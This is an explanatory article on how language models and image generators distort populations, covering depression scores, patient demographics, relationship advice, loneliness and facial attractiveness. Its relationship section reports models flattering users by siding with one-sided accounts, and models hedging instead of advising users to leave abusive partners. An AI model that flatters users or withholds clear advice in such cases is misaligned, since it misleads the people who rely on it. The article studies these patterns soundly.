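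For 100 full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which human experts wrote for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves on this measure.

Publication bias can't directly explain this result, because each model had the original text and only had to keep the limits on its claims. Models may have learned this tendency from headlines and popular science writing, where claims like "coffee protects the heart" are more common than sentences specifying that a study followed 400 Danish nurses. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test where the tendency came from. Their measure also counts overgeneralisations that make a treatment look worse, such as a summary that turns "the drug did not reduce pain in these patients" into "the drug does not reduce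 pain".

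## Depression and disease in models, text and the population

The health tasks in the survey benchmark showed that models often get rates of illness wrong, but not whether their estimates were too high or too low. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) measured the direction of the error for depression.

The study uses the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that doctors and survey researchers use to screen for depression. People report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of eight problems, such as low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 24. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild and 20 or more as severe. Doctors usually consider treatment once the total reaches 10, instead of waiting to see whether the symptoms pass.

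Keough wrote 120 short profiles that combine race, gender identity, income and relationship status. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7 each answered the questionnaire 60 times for every profile, for a total of 28,800 completed questionnaires. Half of the prompts presented the profile as a clinician's notes and half as a self-description ("I am single"). In every prompt, Keough instructed the model to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms for that kind of person in the US population.

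The real figures come from a national health survey, NHANES, in which interviewers asked American adults the same eight questions between 2005 and 2018. The survey doesn't record gender identity, so the comparisons leave out the transgender profiles, which made up half of the total.

### Too high in every group

| Group | Survey average | Models' average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2.9 | 7.2 | +4.2 |
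| Black | 3.2 | 7.0 | +3.8 |
| Hispanic | 3.2 | 7.1 | +4.0 |
| Asian | 2.2 | 6.1 | +3.9 |
| Men | 2.5 | 6.6 | +4.1 |
| Women | 3.4 | 7.4 | +4.0 |
| Low income | 4.3 | 9.7 | +5.5 |
| Middle income | 3.1 | 6.3 | +3.2 |
| High income | 2.2 | 5.0 | +2.8 |

The models' scores were too high in every group, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The largest gap, for the low-income profiles, is overstated because those profiles also mentioned Medicaid, and people on Medicaid score higher than other people with low incomes. Compared with adults who have both a low income and Medicaid, the models' scores were 4.2 points too high.

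Some differences between groups also disappeared in the models' estimates. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, but the models put them 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The models correctly rated poorer people as more depressed, but more than doubled the gap between low and high incomes.

Of the simulated answers, 18.2% reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of adults. This share varied a lot between models. DeepSeek's was 9.4%, fairly close to the real one, even though its average score was 4.8 points too high. It gave 87% of its simulated people a score between 5 and 9, which indicates mild depression, and few scored higher. Gemini's average was only 3.3 points too high, but 23.6% of its answers reached the threshold.

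### Plausible one at a time

Most of the invented patients look reasonable individually, and a clinician would have no reason to doubt one person with a score of 7. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, so someone with a total of 10 or more should normally score at least 2 on one of those two questions. Among the high-scoring answers, 2.7% broke this rule, compared with about 10.4% if the models had combined their answers at random, though GLM-4.7 did no better than random. This is a single arithmetical check, and Keough didn't ask clinicians to review the cases.

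Too many of the simulated people score about 7. In the simulation, 55% of answers totalled between 5 and 9, compared with 15% of real adults, and the most common total was 8. In the survey, 77% of adults scored 4 or below, and the most common total was 0. About one adult in 170 scores 20 or more, but none of the 14,400 simulated answers in the comparison reached 20.

Severe cases could be missing because the prompt requested likely answers for one profile at a time. A model that always gives the likeliest answer leaves out rare ones, much as GPT-4.1 left out Colorado's uninsured residents. But such a model would mostly give scores near 0, because those are the most common in reality, so the prompt can't explain an average of 7.

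A habit of avoiding both ends of the scale could explain both errors. The models answered "not at all" 34% of the time, compared with about 75% for real people, and "nearly every day" 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9%. Since most real answers are at the bottom of the scale, a preference for middling answers raises the total. A model that answered "several days" to all eight questions would score 8. Keough suspects instead that the models have learned what a depressed person looks like without learning how depression is distributed, but says the experiment can't rule out a general habit of avoiding extreme answers.

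If the models had leaned toward the ideal score, which is 0, their scores would have been too low. Selective writing would raise the scores, which matches the result, because people have more reason to publish a completed depression questionnaire when it shows depression, and teaching materials mostly describe patients who have the condition. But Keough compared the models only with the population and didn't measure the text.

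### Newer surveys, suggestive prompts and cheap models

Keough queried the models in the winter of 2025–26, and depression had become more common since the survey years in the main comparison. The average score rose from 2.98 in 2005–2018 to 3.97 in 2021–2023. Some of that rise may not be real, because the later survey let people answer on a computer instead of telling an interviewer, and people report embarrassing symptoms more often that way. The computer option also makes the later survey a better match for a model's written answers. Compared with this survey, the models' errors shrink by 0.86 to 1.28 points, but the smallest error is still 1.8 points.

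The wording of the prompt is a harder problem. It asked for the answers of a "Standardized Patient", which in medical teaching means an actor who plays someone with an illness. A model could reasonably take that as a request for somebody unwell, although the prompt also asked for statistical accuracy. To see how much this might matter, Keough compares the models' overall average with those of several groups of real people:

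| Group | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| American adults, 2005–2018 | 3.0 |
| American adults, 2021–2023 | 4.0 |
| Primary-care patients | 4.6 to 5.6 |
| Volunteers in an internet panel | 6.4 |
| The models' invented people | 7.0 |
| Patients starting antidepressants | 12.0 |

The models' average is still 1.4 to 2.4 points above the estimate for primary-care patients. Keough had to reconstruct that estimate from subgroup figures in a 2008 paper, and a current one might be higher. Together, the old data and the suggestion of a patient could therefore explain most of the gap. If the models were supposed to represent the general population, their scores were clearly too high, but how much too high is much less certain.

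The way the prompt described the person mattered less. Scores were only 0.3 points higher with a clinician's notes than with a self-description.

Keough chose inexpensive models because a company that simulates thousands of patients would probably use them. The two newer ones, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.7 and 3.3 points too high, compared with 4.8 and 4.9 for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The best models of late 2026 may do better, but four models aren't enough to establish a trend.

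### Why subtracting a constant would not repair the error

A researcher could not correct the models' scores by subtracting the roughly four points they added on average. Subtracting 4.8 points from each of DeepSeek's scores would give the right average, but the share of invented people who may need treatment, which had been nearly right, would fall to almost zero, compared with 7.5% of real adults. An invented person would need an original score of about 15 to still reach the treatment threshold, and DeepSeek's scores averaged about 8, with a standard deviation of only 1.65.

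Subtracting a different amount for each group would correct the group averages but leave the spread within each group unchanged. It would also be inaccurate for some people who belong to several groups at once. When Keough estimated separate adjustments for race, gender, income and relationship status and added them up, the total was off by about 0.4 points for some combinations.

The models also changed which symptoms occur together. Tiredness and feelings of worthlessness were almost unrelated in the invented high-income people, but low-income ones with more of one tended to have less of the other. Keough picked this pair because it differed the most out of 28, so it is weak evidence by itself. But across all the pairs, the income groups differed by much more than chance would produce, and subtracting points from the totals doesn't change that.

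Keough also counts it as a failure that two answers to the same prompt fell into different severity bands about a third of the time. This variation is a serious problem if a program records one answer as a patient's result, but not a fault in a simulated population, because real people with the same profile differ too. Based on the survey's proportions, two American adults picked at random would fall into different bands about 38% of the time.

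### GPT-4's patients

For other diseases, researchers have measured the text as well, building on an experiment in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. In that experiment, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and sex with published American figures.

GPT-4 exaggerated real demographic differences in disease. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, but 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black and 84% were female. Women made up 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients. The real share is about 66%, according to Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian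 patients, but overrepresented them among patients with hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

Asking GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also had little effect, so a low temperature can't have caused the skew. GPT-4 must have put nearly all of its probability on one kind of patient.

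### Counting words near diseases

In *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), Hansen, Andersen and colleagues searched for the same 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) built to resemble the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They listed words for each disease, race and sex, then counted how often a word for a race or sex appeared within 50 words of a word for a disease.

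About 43% of disease mentions had a word for men or women nearby, but only about 8% had a word for a racial group. The table breaks down those racial mentions.

| Group | Share of racial mentions near diseases | Share of US population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Relative to population, Black people were mentioned about six times as often as White people. Some of this reflects real differences in health, since the list includes several diseases that are more common among Black Americans. But for every disease except hepatitis B, Black people made up a larger share of mentions than of actual patients. The researchers suggest that writers treat White as the default and mention race mainly when a patient isn't White.

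This crude kind of counting treats "He discovered ovarian cancer" as a link between men and ovarian cancer, and "black" and "white" as races even when they describe colours. Counting colours as races could make other groups look rarer than they are. If half of the "black" and "white" mentions had nothing to do with race, the Hispanic share of real racial mentions would be about 13.5% instead of 7.9%.

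### Where GPT-4 and the text disagree

Hansen and colleagues then compared the text with GPT-4's patients and with real ones. Each entry here is relative to the group's real share of patients:

| Group and disease | In the text | In GPT-4's patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, hypertension | Slightly too high | Far too high |
| Asian, hepatitis B | Slightly too high | Far too high |
| Hispanic, tuberculosis | Too low | Too high |

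If GPT-4 had copied the text's proportions, its figures would match the text's in all three rows. The first two rows could still be explained by the model learning a skew from text and then exaggerating it. The tuberculosis row can't, because exaggerating the text's skew would have given GPT-4 too few Hispanic patients, and it had too many. Colour words may account for part of the low Hispanic share in the text, but they can't explain GPT-4's excess.

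RedPajama is only a stand-in for GPT-4's unpublished training data. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by studying two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, that were trained only on a public collection of text called the Pile. The researchers counted how often words for racial groups and sexes appeared near the names of 89 diseases in the Pile. They then measured the probability that the models assigned to sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America" and used it to rank the groups for each disease. For 15 of the diseases, they also had official health statistics.

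The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official ones. They were usually closer to the text, but for race, a model's top-ranked group often wasn't the one that appeared most in the text. The models nearly always ranked Hispanic people second from last, whereas in the text Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases. So the mismatch remains even when the researchers know exactly what text the models were trained on.

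The comparison with official statistics is less convincing for race. The statistics give the rate of a disease within each group, while the test sentences describe who most of the patients are. Suppose 20% of Indigenous people and 15% of White people have a disease. Most American patients would still be White, because there are far more White people. A model that preferred "patients are usually White" would be right, but its ranking would differ from the official one.

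The results for sex largely avoid this problem, because there are about as many men as women. The models' rankings again had no correlation with the official ones, and they followed the text more clearly than the rankings for race did. This is better evidence that a skew in the text can reach a model, but it is still limited, because the real figures cover only 15 diseases and the larger models followed the text less closely than the smaller ones.

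The two studies also differ on which race was mentioned most in the text. White was the most frequently mentioned race for 87 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, while Black people had the most mentions overall in RedPajama. The studies used different collections and word lists. Both counts also include colours, as in "white blood cells", so neither reliably shows how often writers mention a patient's race.

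A later study, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), found a similar mismatch in hospital language. It tested whether a small model links words such as "refused" and "cooperative" to the same racial groups as clinical text does. In seven of 12 comparisons, the model showed the opposite association from the text, about as often as expected by chance. For example, "refused" was more common in the text for Black patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for them.

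### The same test on newer models

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Zack's experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The comparison is approximate because the GPT-4 figures come from Zack's earlier study. But the new prompts specified American patients, which should have helped the newer models.

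*First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow the real distribution of patients. All five still deviated from it significantly for all ten conditions tested. This doesn't show that the models had the wrong figures, because they wrote each case separately, and a model that can state the right distribution may still be unable to sample from it.

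Sex was skewed too. According to *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men, compared with about half of real ones. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions. The newer GPT-4o did so in 11 and over-represented women in the other four.

The problem extends beyond American stereotypes about race. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared the patients invented by three Chinese models with Chinese national data. The invented patients were too often male, highly educated, well paid and from the Han majority. They resemble the young professionals whom other models invented from personality questionnaires, and their profile is hard to explain by stereotypes about who gets ill.

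### A higher risk is not a majority

Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of its cases. The model chose a patient's race or sex because a disease was "more prevalent in" that group, but it never cited any figures. It seemed to choose a typical patient rather than draw one at random from all patients.

This suggests how GPT-4's errors could arise. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 12% of the population as in everyone else. The group then accounts for 0.12 × 3 / (0.12 × 3 + 0.88), or about 29%, of patients. If a model has learned only that the group has a higher risk, and picks a member of it every time, the group's share becomes 100%.

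Explicit statements of risk could also explain why GPT-4 went against the text on tuberculosis. One sentence that gives the higher risk among Hispanic people may influence a model more than a thousand passing mentions of other groups, but a word count counts every mention equally. Selective writing could still be involved, since medical writers mention the groups in which a disease is unusually common and have less reason to describe its ordinary patients. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has counted such sentences and compared them with models' answers. Hansen and colleagues suggest another hypothesis, that models connect race with poverty and poverty with illness.

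Other evidence shows that word frequency does matter for learning facts. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested whether models could expand medical abbreviations. The models' accuracy correlated at 0.56 to 0.72 with how often the abbreviation and its meaning appeared together in training text. A fact may need to appear many times before a model learns it, and the model may still not learn how many patients the fact applies to.

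Changing the training text also changes the skew, though not in a way researchers can easily predict. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested how readily models prescribed opioids to different groups, and found that models trained on medical text favoured different groups from models trained on general web pages. Later training changes the skew further. In Chen and colleagues' tests, every further-trained version of the larger Llama 2 model leaned more toward women and less toward Black patients than the original.

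### Inventing a patient and diagnosing one

The same skew may also affect diagnosis, which matters more in practice because doctors rarely need an invented patient. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or sex. In seven cases, this significantly changed how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One patient was a sexually active teenager whose sore throat came from glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian boys and 84% of Black boys. It ranked gonorrhoea first for the rest.

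Xing and Gouliev ran a similar test on ten of these cases with newer models. Race made a significant difference in eight cases for Grok 3, four for Llama 3.3 and two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in none for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3. The test used only ten answers per case and race, so it could have missed small effects. Still, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had invented patients of the wrong races for every condition. A model can apparently invent stereotyped patients without applying the stereotype when a user describes a real set of symptoms.

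## Relationship advice: Reddit and chatbots compared

When a researcher compared four inexpensive chatbots with an online relationship advice forum, the chatbots recommended leaving a partner much less often than the forum's users did. A model that copied what people write online about relationships would probably tell its users to break up too often. People who are content with their partners have little reason to ask strangers for advice, so these forums are full of affairs, lies and controlling behaviour, and many of the replies recommend leaving.

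### How a forum selects its stories and replies

The forum is r/relationship_advice, a section of Reddit with about 2 million visitors a week. People describe a problem anonymously, other users comment, and votes determine which posts and comments most readers see. Pirate Wires' *Is Technology Destroying Marriage?* (2025) describes an analysis by George Shao, a computer science student who used AI to sort the forum's top-voted comments since 2010 by the kind of advice they give. Breaking up or cutting off contact is now the most common advice, at roughly half, while advice to talk, compromise or give each other space has declined. The analysis covered 1.1 million comments, according to Levkoff, in *Should you trust Reddit relationship advice?*

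Posts with an obvious villain do well. In one, a boyfriend had stolen the money the writer was saving for vet bills, and the top comment was "Dump him and call the cops." Commenters who say the answer depends on what the writer left out may be right, but they seldom get the most votes. Some users also suspect that people now post AI-written stories to attract attention. If so, part of the forum doesn't describe real relationships.

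Commenters could often advise leaving without being too harsh, because people who should leave may be more likely to post. Suppose leaving is the right choice for 10% of people who have doubts about their relationship, and those people are ten times as likely to post as the rest. Leaving would then be the right advice for about 53% of posts, even if commenters judged every case perfectly. A model that learned from the forum which stories call for leaving could still give good advice to a user who described a problem in detail. Its advice would be more likely to be wrong for a user who gave few details, because it would have to rely on what is usual in the forum.

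Doubts about a relationship are common. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (Boto-García and Perali, 2023) estimated that about 44% of people in a sample of current couples had at some point considered ending the relationship. The study used a list experiment, in which participants report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so they don't have to reveal which ones. Some participants get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share for whom it is true. People who had doubts and stayed, like those in this sample, probably write about it less than people in the middle of a crisis.

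The forum may still give a better picture of relationship problems than some professional sources. In *Dirty Laundry*, Entwistle, Horn and colleagues analysed posts by 184,631 people on r/relationships, a similar forum, and found that the mix of problems was closer to the general population's than the mix in studies of counselling. In those studies, only about 1% of couples raise abuse as a problem, while 5% to 6% of Americans experience abuse or violence from a partner in a given year. But this comparison covers the kinds of problems people have, and is little help in estimating how many relationships are in serious trouble.

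### 11,565 posts and four chatbots

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares Reddit comments with chatbot replies to 11,565 posts from October 2025 to January 2026. Each post had at least one well-received comment of 200 characters or more, and the highest-voted of these served as the human advice. The four chatbots were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Ministral 8B and GPT-4.1-nano. Each received only the text of the post, without its title or any instructions, so its reply could offer advice, sympathy or questions.

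To compare so many answers, van Nuenen counted words and phrases. The "leave ratio" is the share of words like "leave", "divorce" and "dump" in a combined count of those words and words like "stay", "communicate" and "forgive". The certainty ratio is the share of confident words, such as "definitely", in a combined count of confident words and hedges, such as "perhaps". Another measure compares phrases that give permission to act, such as "you can leave", with phrases that only offer support, such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard".

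| Measure | Top Reddit comments | Gemini | DeepSeek | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where the forum most agreed | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Certainty ratio | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Permission phrases per supportive phrase | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

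The second row covers the 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. Many of these posts describe abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. The models' average leave ratio on them was 0.46, about half the figure for the top comments.

One woman posted that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano said her frustration was understandable and suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Not every model reply was this gentle. DeepSeek ended its reply to another woman with "RUN." Her boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his apartment.

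### What the word counts can and can't measure

The leave ratio is a crude measure of advice because it counts words, so it isn't the share of answers that recommend a break-up. "Leave him, because he will never compromise or forgive you" scores one-third, since it contains one word for leaving and two for staying. Long answers are especially likely to get a middling score. A chatbot that recommends leaving and then explains why counselling won't help uses words from both lists, while a commenter who just writes "leave" scores 1.

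Two people checked the measures by comparing 50 pairs of human and model answers for how strongly they favoured leaving. Both saw a clear difference in only 20 pairs, but in all 20 they agreed on which answer favoured leaving more. Overall, they judged the human comment to favour leaving more in 76% of cases. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

The ratio of permission to supportive phrases was 5:1 in people and about 1:4 in models. This reversal could come from models giving less permission to act or adding more sympathy. If they gave permission as often as the commenters but used 20 times as many supportive phrases, the ratio would still change from 5:1 to 5:20, or 1:4. The models used phrases of empathy more than 100 times as often as the commenters did. Much of the reversal may therefore come from added sympathy, which a user could skip to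 reach the same advice.

Van Nuenen argues that the models' caution acts as a ceiling, because the gap between them and the forum widens as commenters agree more. The published figures support this only weakly. The models' average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the 153 chosen because commenters favoured leaving, so the models responded to the more serious stories. Their ratio was 51% of the top comments' ratio on all posts and 53% on the 153, so the proportion stayed about the same. The paper puts the gap on the 153 posts at 0.30, but its figures for the individual models imply 0.41. Choosing posts this way also raises the human figure, which would widen the gap even if the models judged every case sensibly.

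### Why the models don't sound like the forum

These results count against the simplest version of the prediction, in which a model repeats the most common advice on advice forums. They don't show that selective writing had no effect on the models. Training text also includes counsellors' websites, magazine columns and self-help books, which are often written for couples who want to stay together. A model that copied these sources would recommend conversation and counselling, much as these four did. The posts are also too recent to be in the models' training data. If Shao is right about the trend, commenters in the older threads that the models may have learned from recommended leaving less often.

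At least some of the models had apparently learned to write like the forum's users, but used another style by default. When van Nuenen told the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter there would, their gap with the forum shrank by 48% for hedging and by 38% for advice to leave. DeepSeek began one answer with "DUMP HER". But the gap in permission phrases grew by 77%, and GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.

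Failing to notice harm doesn't explain the gap either. On 891 posts, all four models classified the problem as a harmful one, such as a boundary violation, when asked to categorize it. Their average leave ratio on those posts was still 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments.

Van Nuenen considers safety training the most plausible cause, but says the mixture of training text and the general design of assistants could also contribute. The study compared finished models, so it can't separate these possible causes. Giving the same posts to one model before and after preference training could.

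A chatbot may give cautious answers because its developer wants it to. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" and should help the person think it through. OpenAI announced this policy after releasing GPT-4.1-nano, so the policy can't explain that model's answers.

Researchers' scoring rules can encourage the same restraint. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, had GPT-4o grade five models' advice by rules based on person-centred counselling, which mark down answers that present one course of action as the only right one. On break-up questions, 100% of o4-mini's answers and 81% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were safe by this standard. Claude often lost points for telling users to leave clearly abusive partners. If raters in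 preference training use similar standards, they will teach models to avoid such advice, whatever the training text contains.

Other researchers would penalise the opposite fault. In an example from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a user with two children who has fought with a partner every day for six months asks whether to try therapy or separate. An answer that says both options have merit and only the user can decide counts as a failure, because the user asked for help deciding.

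### Hearing one side of the story

A chatbot that is cautious about a single post may be less cautious in a conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier flagged sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of the conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

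Anthropic links this to users pushing back, which happened in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. In Cahyono and Subramanian's tests, models also tended to move toward whatever the user wanted. When a user said they had decided against doing something and asked for agreement, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek moved toward "no" in over 70% of cases. A chatbot could therefore recommend a break-up because the user already wants one, even if it hasn't copied any forum. Anthropic later trained Claude on invented relationship conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on such topics, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

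Reddit's commenters also hear only one side, which is one reason not to treat their advice as the right answer. They can't check the story, and they don't know whether the writer can afford to leave or can leave safely. They also agree more often when a story is familiar. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the 153 posts but only 8% of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences rarely produce agreement. To find out whether commenters or chatbots give better advice, researchers would need to have experts rate it or learn what happened to the people who followed it.

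### Divorce, sex and friendship

A model's advice is also a poor guide to its estimates of what is common. A model could estimate that half of all marriages end in divorce and still recommend counselling to every couple, or estimate 5% and still advise a frightened user to leave. A better test is to ask the model about relationships in general and compare its answers with survey results.

No published comparison of this kind appears to cover divorce, infidelity, frequency of sex or number of friends. None of the 169 tasks in Plečko and colleagues' benchmark concerns these topics. One of their ten datasets, the General Social Survey, includes questions for Americans about marriage and sex, but the benchmark uses only its questions on politics. Da Silva and colleagues told models whether each person was married but did not ask them to estimate how many people are married.

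A model can recall the published divorce rate, so researchers could also test its picture of marriage indirectly. They could have it invent a thousand married couples and then count the affairs, or they could describe a couple who have sex twice a month and ask it whether that is unusual. More affairs than in real marriages would suggest that the model is drawing on the forum's stories, and fewer would suggest that it leans toward an ideal of marriage.

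### Who is lonely

Loneliness is the exception, because a recent study did compare models with a survey. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used a 2022 survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden that asked people how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores 1 ("hardly ever or never"), 2 ("some of the time") or 3 ("often"), so totals run from 3 to 9. In all four countries, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than people aged 65 or over, with average scores of about 5.2 and 4.1.

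The researchers tested Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra in two ways. In one, each model answered the three questions as a person of a given country and age group, 50 times for each of three prompt wordings. In the other, it estimated what share of the group would get each total score. The table gives the signed errors, averaged over the four countries.

| Model | Method | Error, ages 18–34 | Error, ages 65 and over |
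| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 4 | Answers as a person | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Estimates the shares | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Answers as a person | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Estimates the shares | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Answers as a person | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Estimates the shares | −0.4 | −0.1 |

When answering as a person, Mistral and Terra greatly overstated how lonely older people are. Mistral reversed the real age difference in France, Italy and Poland, and Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Mistral was less accurate in every country when the person's age was given. Li and colleagues note that the pattern fits the stereotype of the lonely old person, but they didn't test whether the stereotype caused it or count how often people write about loneliness at each age.

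A habit of choosing middling answers may also contribute, as it may have in the depression questionnaire. Someone who answers "some of the time" to all three questions scores 6, and older people's scores averaged almost exactly 6 in Terra's answers for Italy and Poland and in Mistral's for France and Italy. But this habit alone can't explain why the same models gave younger people lower scores.

The models were mostly more accurate when asked to estimate the shares. Terra's estimates for older people were close to the survey in every country, even though it exaggerated their loneliness when speaking as one of them. However, all three models underestimated young people's loneliness in all four countries, by between 0.1 and 1.0 points. A model that used these estimates to tell a lonely 25-year-old how common the feeling is would make it seem rarer than it is.

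The exact errors depend on the wording and on the survey. Terra's age difference in Sweden ranged from −1.70 to +0.90 across the three wordings. DeepSeek's figures for older people are less reliable because the researchers had to discard more of its answers. In a second survey, which recruited people from online panels, the age difference in France was only about half as large as in the main survey.

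The closest evidence on friendship comes from studies that compare friendship networks invented by models with real ones. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), the invented networks scored 0.61 on a standard measure of how often two friends of the same person also know each other, while real networks scored 0.45. An earlier study, *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024), found that models also exaggerated how much friends share political views. Its invented networks scored 0.52 to 0.64 for polarisation, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for real online networks. Models could have learned this from news about political division, since friendships that cross party lines rarely make a story, but the study did not test that explanation. Neither study tested whether models can accurately estimate how many friends people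 usually have.

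## Faces and bodies more attractive than the population's

Most research on how AI depicts people's looks concerns image generators. Far fewer studies test how attractive, heavy or tall people are in language models' writing. Some findings about pictures probably apply to writing too, because both kinds of system learn from what people chose to publish, and developers often train both further on raters' preferences. Chatbots also write many of the descriptions that image generators work from. The size of the error doesn't carry over, because a picture of a face always shows how attractive it is, while a text may never describe a character's face.

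### Prompts that never mention looks

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 image generators from 2022 to 2026. They asked each for images of people such as a Korean female lawyer or a Nigerian male cook, using 14 racial or national groups, both sexes and eight occupations. Some prompts left out one of these details, and none mentioned looks. The researchers compared the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections.

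Three computer programs scored every face. Two predict how people would rate its attractiveness, one based on ratings from China and the other on a multi-ethnic collection of faces called MEBeauty. The third measures how closely a face resembles those labelled "attractive" in a set of celebrity photographs. On average, the generated faces scored 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations above the comparison photographs. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.23 puts the average generated face above about 89% of the comparison photographs.

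The researchers also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. Raters saw only an oval cut-out of each face, so hair, clothes and background couldn't influence them. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored significantly higher, by 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) to 2.06 points (OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5). Raters gave the generated faces higher scores for both sexes and in all six broad racial groups.

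Research photographs aren't a random sample of the population, and the measured gap depends heavily on which collection is used. The program based on Chinese ratings gave an average gap of 1.98 standard deviations against one set of standardised portraits but only 0.06 against the MEBeauty photographs, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Collections built to study beauty may contain unusually attractive people. The two main programs gave gaps of 1.50 and 1.12 against a separate database of about 10,000 American adults, while the celebrity-based program rated the generated faces slightly below the real ones.

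Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of the generated faces outscored the median fashion model. The share was 37% for faces from prompts that asked for a woman. No human raters compared generated faces with fashion models, so these figures come from the two main programs.

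### Newer generators, scored by programs and by people

Generated faces seem to be becoming more ordinary when programs score them, but not when people rate them. This table gives both gaps for some of the generators, with the programs' scores averaged over all three programs.

| Generator | Gap according to programs (standard deviations) | Gap according to people (points out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
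| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.0 | 0.34 |

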